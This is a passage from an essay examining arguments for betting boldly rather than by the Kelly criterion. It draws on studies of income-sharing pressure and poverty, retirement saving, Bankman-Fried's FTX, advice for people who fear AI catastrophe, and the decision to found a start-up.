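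Women who had to make the announcement, or pay to avoid it, were about 10 percentage points more likely to stay at or below 80 than women whose choices remained private. Among women with close relatives in the room, the difference was 42 points. Men showed no such effect. Women who stayed at or below 80 gave up expected profit, since each shilling invested returned 2.5 on average. Jakiela and Ozier estimate from all the choices that women acted as if others would take about 4% of their visible income, or 8% with relatives present.

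So the pressure is real, but it led these women to take less risk. The experiment made savings secret and the risky investment visible, while Mowshowitz has in mind people whose savings are visible, so the result doesn't directly refute him. It does show that people who can hide money will do so, even at some cost.

The size of the tax also matters. With an 8% tax, $500 in cash leaves $460. An even-money bet at the usual bookmaker's odds returns an average of $477, assuming the winner protects every dollar. Few people would accept an even chance of losing everything for an average gain of $17. The tax may be much higher elsewhere. In a study by Carranza and colleagues, full-time factory workers in Côte d'Ivoire reported giving 25% to 35% of their income to people outside their households. The study's estimates of the effective tax on extra earnings range from about 9% to 40%, depending on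 how strongly workers respond to pay. At 40%, the cash leaves $300 while the bet still averages $477, and the bet begins to look sensible for someone with no other way to protect the money.

Carranza and colleagues offered some of the 474 workers a private bank account that took in any earnings above a chosen level and locked them away for three to nine months. Of those offered the account, 43% opened one, and earnings across that whole group rose by 9.4%. In a follow-up experiment, 60% accepted a private account, but only 14% accepted one that the bank would reveal to people they knew. Transfers to other households didn't measurably fall.

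This supports Mowshowitz's premise better than his conclusion. He says the goal is to turn cash into protected property, skills or relationships, and a locked account achieves something close to that without gambling. Gambling makes sense only for someone who has no such option, or who needs more than he could save.

According to the "desperation threshold" model, people just above the level of their basic needs avoid risk because they have a lot to lose, while those below it take risks because they have little to lose. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) tested whether people behave this way by surveying 472 adults in France and the UK monthly for up to a year. In each survey, they asked people to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum ranging from €100 to €700.

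| Group | Preferred the gamble to a larger average sum | Refused every gamble |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to essential costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by their own sense of security | 12% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among people with the least, though the rise from 6% to 8.4% could be chance. Even in the poorest groups, refusing every gamble was at least twice as common as accepting bad ones. The model predicts that risk-taking falls and then rises again as resources shrink. De Courson and colleagues found this full pattern only when they used people's own sense of security and one of two statistical methods. The gambles were also hypothetical. The study suggests that a few people in difficulty think as Mowshowitz describes, but most become more careful.

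### Saving for a retirement of unknown length

In his last case, "You Bet Your Life", Mowshowitz criticizes how people save for retirement. The conventional advice is to move from stocks to bonds with age. He objects that this treats retirement as reaching one target number, when nobody knows how long they will live, how healthy they will be or what money will buy. Bonds protect against ordinary falls in the stock market but not against larger upheavals, and he finds it odd for anyone close to death to try to play safe at all.

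Much of this comes from *Against the barbell strategy*, an essay by Ben Hoffman. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb recommends this strategy, which is to keep most of one's assets in something extremely safe and make small bets with large possible gains. Hoffman replies that no asset is that safe. A US government bond is safe in dollar terms, but it is little help if the dollar collapses or the state seizes one's property. Friends in other fields, a family, or land that one knows well may offer better protection.

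In the comments, gjm complained that Mowshowitz criticises what people do at length but says very little about what they should do instead. The essay most obviously reads as advice that old people should stay in stocks, and gjm couldn't find anything in it to justify that. Mowshowitz answered that he couldn't safely give investment advice, especially advice riskier than the standard kind, and that what to do was a separate and complicated topic. He did say that bonds offer a false security that isn't worth giving up much expected value for.

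gjm's objection is a good one, and the essay's own reasoning makes it stronger. If future earnings count as a resource, people should hold fewer stocks as they age. Take someone who always wants 40% of total resources in stocks. At 30, with savings of $50,000 and future earnings worth $950,000, that means $400,000 of stocks, so every dollar saved should go into them. At 65, with savings of $800,000 and a pension worth $200,000, it means the same $400,000, which is now half of the savings. This person has followed the conventional advice without becoming any more timid. The reasoning does assume fairly secure wages, and it is weaker for someone whose job would disappear in a market crash.

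Safety still matters even though death is certain. Mowshowitz says that the remaining years of a retiree who runs out of money "are going to suck", while money left over at death brings only a small benefit. Someone with those preferences and just enough to live on should be careful.

How careful a retiree should be depends on how much they spend. For illustration, suppose a 65-year-old has $600,000, inflation-protected bonds return 1% a year above inflation, and stocks return 5% but might fall by 40% in the first year. The table shows the age at which the money runs out.

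| Yearly spending | Bonds | Stocks, no crash | Stocks, early crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100 | never | 104 |
| $30,000 | 87 | never | 82 |
| $40,000 | 81 | 93 | 76 |

The retiree who spends $20,000 can hold either stocks or bonds, and might as well hold stocks if she wants to leave something to her children. The one who spends $40,000 will run out of money at 81 if she holds bonds, so stocks may be her only chance of keeping up her spending into her nineties. Mowshowitz's argument works for both of them, but it is least convincing for the retiree in between, who can expect her money to last until 87 in bonds and could run out five years earlier if she holds stocks and they crash.

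All three have choices besides stocks and bonds. They can spend less after a bad year, or use part of their savings to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. An insurer can pay each survivor more than she could safely draw from her own bonds, because customers who die early leave money in the pool. Mowshowitz expects most retirement savings to be unspent when their owners die, which he considers a waste. Annuities prevent much of that waste without requiring anyone to make a bold bet.

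## How to judge a bold strategic bet: misjudged odds, other people's losses and false deadlines

A bettor who has the facts wrong can use any of Mowshowitz's arguments to justify a bad bet. A founder can overrate the chance of success, ignore what other people would lose if the bet failed, or act on a false deadline.

### Mistaking a 55% coin for a 60% coin

Mowshowitz's main reason for betting less than Kelly is that nobody knows their edge exactly. Suppose a bettor believes a coin lands heads 60% of the time and can bet on it at even money. Full Kelly on that belief is 20% of the bankroll. The table shows the growth rate per bet for different true odds.

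| True chance of heads | Staking 10% | Staking 20% | Staking 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | −0.0010 | −0.0123 | −0.0702 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0001 | −0.0448 |
| 60% | 0.0150 | 0.0201 | −0.0024 |
| 65% | 0.0251 | 0.0404 | 0.0399 |

If a bettor sizes stakes for a coin that wins 60% of the time, but it really wins 55%, betting the full Kelly stake gives almost no growth. Betting half that stake gives expected log growth of 0.0050 per bet, the highest possible with this coin. Betting double the Kelly stake loses half the bankroll about every 15 bets.

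In *Never Go Full Kelly*, SimonM gives a rule for how far to cut the stake, based on a model by Baker and McHale. The bettor divides the estimated edge by its standard deviation, which is roughly how far off the estimate tends to be, to get r. The stake should then be r²/(1 + r²) of the Kelly amount. If the estimated edge is 20% and the typical error is 10 percentage points, r is 2 and the bettor should stake four-fifths of the Kelly amount. If the typical error is 20 points, r is 1 and the stake falls to half the Kelly amount.

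SimonM also recommends moving the estimate toward the market's odds, because other bettors know things too. He quotes Mowshowitz, who would settle on about 80% if the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave one side of an election a 90% chance and the market gave it 62%. The full Kelly bet would then be 47% of the bankroll, down from 74% using the forecast alone.

Abram Demski objected in the comments that someone who has already made all these allowances should stake full Kelly on the resulting probability. SimonM replied that forecasts can be right on average and still be uncertain, and that overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Demski is right about a bettor whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time. If half of the bettor's coins win 55% of the time and half win 65%, staking 20% of the bankroll on each flip gives an average log growth of 0.0201 per bet, the same as with a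 60% coin. But few people forecast that well. People also bet most when they disagree most with the odds on offer, which is when they are most likely to be wrong, so most of them should still stake less than full Kelly.

In the comments under *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, its author accepts this for financial markets, where most people have a negative edge against skilled traders. The author recommends boldness only where no expert is trying to take the other side, such as when hiring a tutor or asking for more money before accepting a job. That is good advice, partly because those bets are small and a wrong estimate does little harm. It is less help to a founder about to stake several years of work.

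Misjudging a bet's odds is less of a problem for someone who must reach a target by a deadline. The *Rounders* debtor, for example, should stake the same amount on a 51% coin as on a 55% one. But he can still misjudge his alternatives and think he is more desperate than he is. A company that gives its cautious plan a 5% chance of saving it and its bold plan 25% should choose the bold plan. If its managers are right about the bold plan but the cautious one really has a 40% chance, that choice lowers the company's chance of survival by 15 percentage points.

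### Bankman-Fried's argument for staking more

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, argued that people who plan to give their money away should bet much more than Kelly. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin explains Bankman-Fried's reasoning and argues that he was wrong even on his own terms.

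Bankman-Fried accepted that an individual should be cautious, because a second million improves one person's life less than the first. But he thought the world's problems were so large that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. On this view, the donor's utility is nearly linear, meaning the second billion is worth almost as much as the first, so the donor should care about average winnings and worry much less about going broke.

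In a Twitter thread in 2020, he imagined having $100,000 and one chance at a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake would be about $10,000. He said he would stake about $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear".

This example doesn't show that he was reckless. If he could repeat the bet, staking half his money each time would give a growth rate of 0.23, compared with 0.60 at the Kelly stake. His bankroll would still grow, as it would at any stake below about 62%.

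The stake doesn't fit his description of himself, either. *Art of risking everything* (Varma, 2024) describes a standard scale of risk aversion on which zero means linear utility, or caring only about the average, and one matches the Kelly criterion. Most people probably fall between one and ten. Staking $50,000 on this bet implies a score of about 0.76, which is closer to Kelly than to linear utility. Someone with a score of 0.5, whose utility rises with the square root of wealth, would stake 99% of the money.

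Bankman-Fried went much further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried defended playing on, with some caveats, such as that the new Earths mustn't interact. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that any are left is 1 in 840.

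### Whether the second billion is worth as much as the first

Constantin's best objection is that donations do less good per dollar as they grow. A charity hires the people it needs most first, and a donor who funds many charities starts with the most promising. She notes that FTX's charitable fund supported many small, new organisations. It had not found one project that could absorb billions by repeating the same work. Mowshowitz also rejected linear utility in his 2023 writing about Bankman-Fried. He pointed out that a business can fail for lack of money, and that Bankman-Fried admitted he didn't know how to use even the money he had.

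Her mathematical objection is weaker. She argues that anyone who bets more than Kelly must accept near-certain ruin, but the $50,000 stake is a counterexample. As a commenter on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* points out, a modest overbet only slows growth. She also says that all-in betting has a high average because of outcomes with zero probability, but as one of her readers replied, such outcomes would add nothing to an average. A long winning streak is extremely unlikely, but its probability isn't zero. As Demski argued against SimonM, a bettor who cares only about the average has no reason to maximise growth.

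A better argument against such a bettor is that he may need his money to make more good bets. Suppose he has $1,000 and can make 100 bets on the 60% coin, with a limit of $1,000 on each. If he always stakes the maximum, he goes broke two times in three and makes an average profit of about $7,300. If he stakes $250 at a time until he has $3,000, and then stakes the maximum, his average profit is about $10,000. So he should start cautiously even though he values every dollar equally. The owner of a profitable company is in a similar position, because losing the company also means losing its future profits.

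Linear utility is a more reasonable assumption for a small donor. Suppose the charities working on some problem have $10 million between them, and one donor plans to add $10,000. On an even-money bet that wins 51% of the time, the Kelly stake for the charities would be 2% of their money, or $200,000. If the donor bets her whole $10,000 and loses, the charities won't be affected much. But if a thousand donors made the same bet on the same coin flip, they could lose as much as the charities already have. Bankman-Fried hoped to give away billions, so his position was closer to that of the thousand donors combined.

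### When customers and creditors bear the loss

Even a good argument for linear utility wouldn't justify betting customers' money, and Constantin says that FTX fraudulently used customer funds for trading. Suppose a trader adds $9 of other people's money to $1 of his own and bets all $10 at even money. If he wins, he keeps the $10 profit, and if he loses, he loses only $1 of his own. He comes out ahead on average whenever his chance of winning is better than 1 in 11, but the people whose money he used can at best get it back.

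An altruist should count other people's losses in full. Bankman-Fried agreed with his interviewer on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that losing everything is very bad for an individual. So by his own reasoning, losing her savings harms a customer more than the same amount helps a large charity.

FTX did not fit any of Mowshowitz's four situations by the time it was risking deposits. Failing to win would have been no catastrophe, because Bankman-Fried already had a successful trading firm, Alameda, when he started the exchange. He had no deadline, and he had no target, since he saw "no reason to stop at just doing well". Losing was possible, and it was unacceptable for customers who could lose their savings. It was also avoidable, because the exchange could have left their deposits alone.

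The decision to start FTX is easier to defend, since he was mostly risking time and money he could afford to lose. Later, according to Constantin, FTX borrowed against its own token, so the potential loss was no longer limited and a fall in the token's price could bring down the company.

An exchange that has already lost its customers' deposits does resemble the debtor in *Rounders*. It has a threshold payoff and a deadline, because it must replace the money before customers ask for it. A huge gamble may be the founder's best chance of escape, but the customers would probably prefer to divide what is left.

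The film's debtor is also gambling partly at his creditor's expense. He could hand the mob his $10,000. If he instead uses bold play at the roulette table, the mob receives $15,000 with a probability of 63.1% and nothing otherwise, an average of $9,465. A company that gambles its last cash while it owes wages puts its staff in the same position as the mob.

People can agree to bear this kind of risk. Varma imagines a group of founders who each stake everything on a separate venture with a good average return. Nearly all of them are ruined, but the group ends up richer on average than a group of Kelly bettors because a rare winner makes so much. A venture capitalist who owns part of many such companies can share in that average. Varma cites Broughman and Wansley, who argue that venture capitalists encourage founders to take big risks by offering them early cash, job security and a soft landing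 if they fail. Unlike FTX's customers, these investors choose the risk and share in the gains.

### When the fate of everyone seems to be at stake

The essay's most sweeping sentence is about people who believe that everyone's fate depends on crossing a threshold or hitting a very precise target. Mowshowitz tells them that "no matter how bad the odds, you deploy everything you have", and adds that there is a deadline, so there is no time for Kelly betting.

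In 2023 Mowshowitz gave much more cautious advice to people who hold a belief of this kind. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* is for readers who fear that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, which he himself considered very likely if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon. He tells them to keep saving, avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and have children if they want them. He also tells them to stay healthy and solvent "in case you are later offered leverage", meaning a real chance to affect the outcome.

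His main reason is that nobody knows when or whether the danger will arrive. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it has to prepare for that now, so gains little. If they don't intend to repay, they will be in serious trouble if the world is still there. He also thinks that living as if there were no future stops being enjoyable long before ten years are up. Savings are useful in a strange future as well as a normal one, and an American who needs to empty a retirement account early can do so in about a week by paying a 10% penalty plus tax.

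The two pieces are consistent if "your best shot" can mean a later one. Suppose a donor could spend $100,000 now to raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. She also sees a 30% chance of a later opportunity to raise it by 0.5 points with the same money. Waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.15 points on average, so she should wait. If the chance of a later opportunity were below 20%, she should spend now.

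Mowshowitz allowed for this in 2023. He said his advice about debt would be different for someone who had a good way to spend the money and was confident enough about how soon and how drastically things will change, though he didn't think such confidence was justified. He also said that people who can improve the outcome by spending now should put less weight on the future.

But the 2018 essay includes none of this. Its sentence applies to anyone who believes a threshold exists, and it assumes the deadline. By 2023 Mowshowitz was addressing people who did believe in a threshold, and he told most of them to carry on with normal lives. The later advice is better, because the size of the stakes doesn't determine whether today is the last chance to act.

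In a later comment under the 2023 post, apparently Mowshowitz himself wrote that he no longer endorses quite everything in it, but that its core messages still seem true and it should probably be updated for 2025. He doesn't seem to have published an update. Another commenter said the post badly needed one because it treats a stall in AI progress as plausible, which now looked much less likely. If there is less time left than Mowshowitz assumed, the case for holding money back is weaker, but a donor still needs something useful to spend it on.

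Not everyone who expects catastrophe follows his advice. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He has stopped saving for retirement and has not added to his 401(k), an American retirement account, in a decade. By his own estimate, he still has some chance, though less than half, of being alive in ten years, when he may want the money. But giving up saving for retirement is a much smaller bet than borrowing heavily or spending everything he has.

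### Starting a company with a one-in-five chance

Bankman-Fried's own example of risk-taking was starting FTX. He was the most optimistic person at his company, and even he gave the exchange only a 20% chance of succeeding. He still estimated that its expected value might be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Constantin replies that anyone should take that bet, and that it requires no unusual attitude to risk. She is right if the 20% is accurate and the founder would lose only what they can spare if the exchange failed.

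A 30-year-old has savings of $50,000 and future earnings worth $950,000. To start a company, she must give up two years' pay, worth $200,000. The table shows how much success must be worth to her to justify the bet, if failure brings nothing.

| Chance of success | If only the average matters | With logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $6.7 million |
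| 5% | $4 million | $69 million |

A 20% chance of $5 million is an easy choice even for a Kelly bettor, but a 5% chance is attractive only to someone who cares almost entirely about the average outcome. So the founder needs to ask where her 20% comes from. Constantin says fewer than one start-up in a thousand grows as large as Bankman-Fried had in mind, and 70% close within ten years. She also cites a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman, who found that a software engineer with typical odds and a typical dislike of risk should be roughly indifferent between founding a company and keeping the job. If the founder believes her odds are much better than usual, she should be able to say what she knows that other founders don't.

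She should then check whether she has to decide now. If a rival is about to sign up the only large customer, she may lose the whole opportunity by waiting. If not, she can keep her job for a few months and spend some evenings finding out whether anyone will pay for the product. She might then learn whether her chance is nearer 20% or 5%.

She also has to support herself for the two years. If she spends $40,000 a year, her savings will last 15 months, however much she might earn later. If investors paid her half her old salary, she could cover her expenses, and her stake would fall to $100,000. With a 20% chance of success and logarithmic utility, she would then need a prize of only about $620,000. Before taking their money, she should agree with them on what result, by what date, would make her stop.

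Finally, she should ask who else loses if the company fails. Investors have agreed to the risk, and employees can agree to it if she tells them how much money is left. Customers who pay in advance usually haven't, so she should keep their money separate until she delivers what they paid for.
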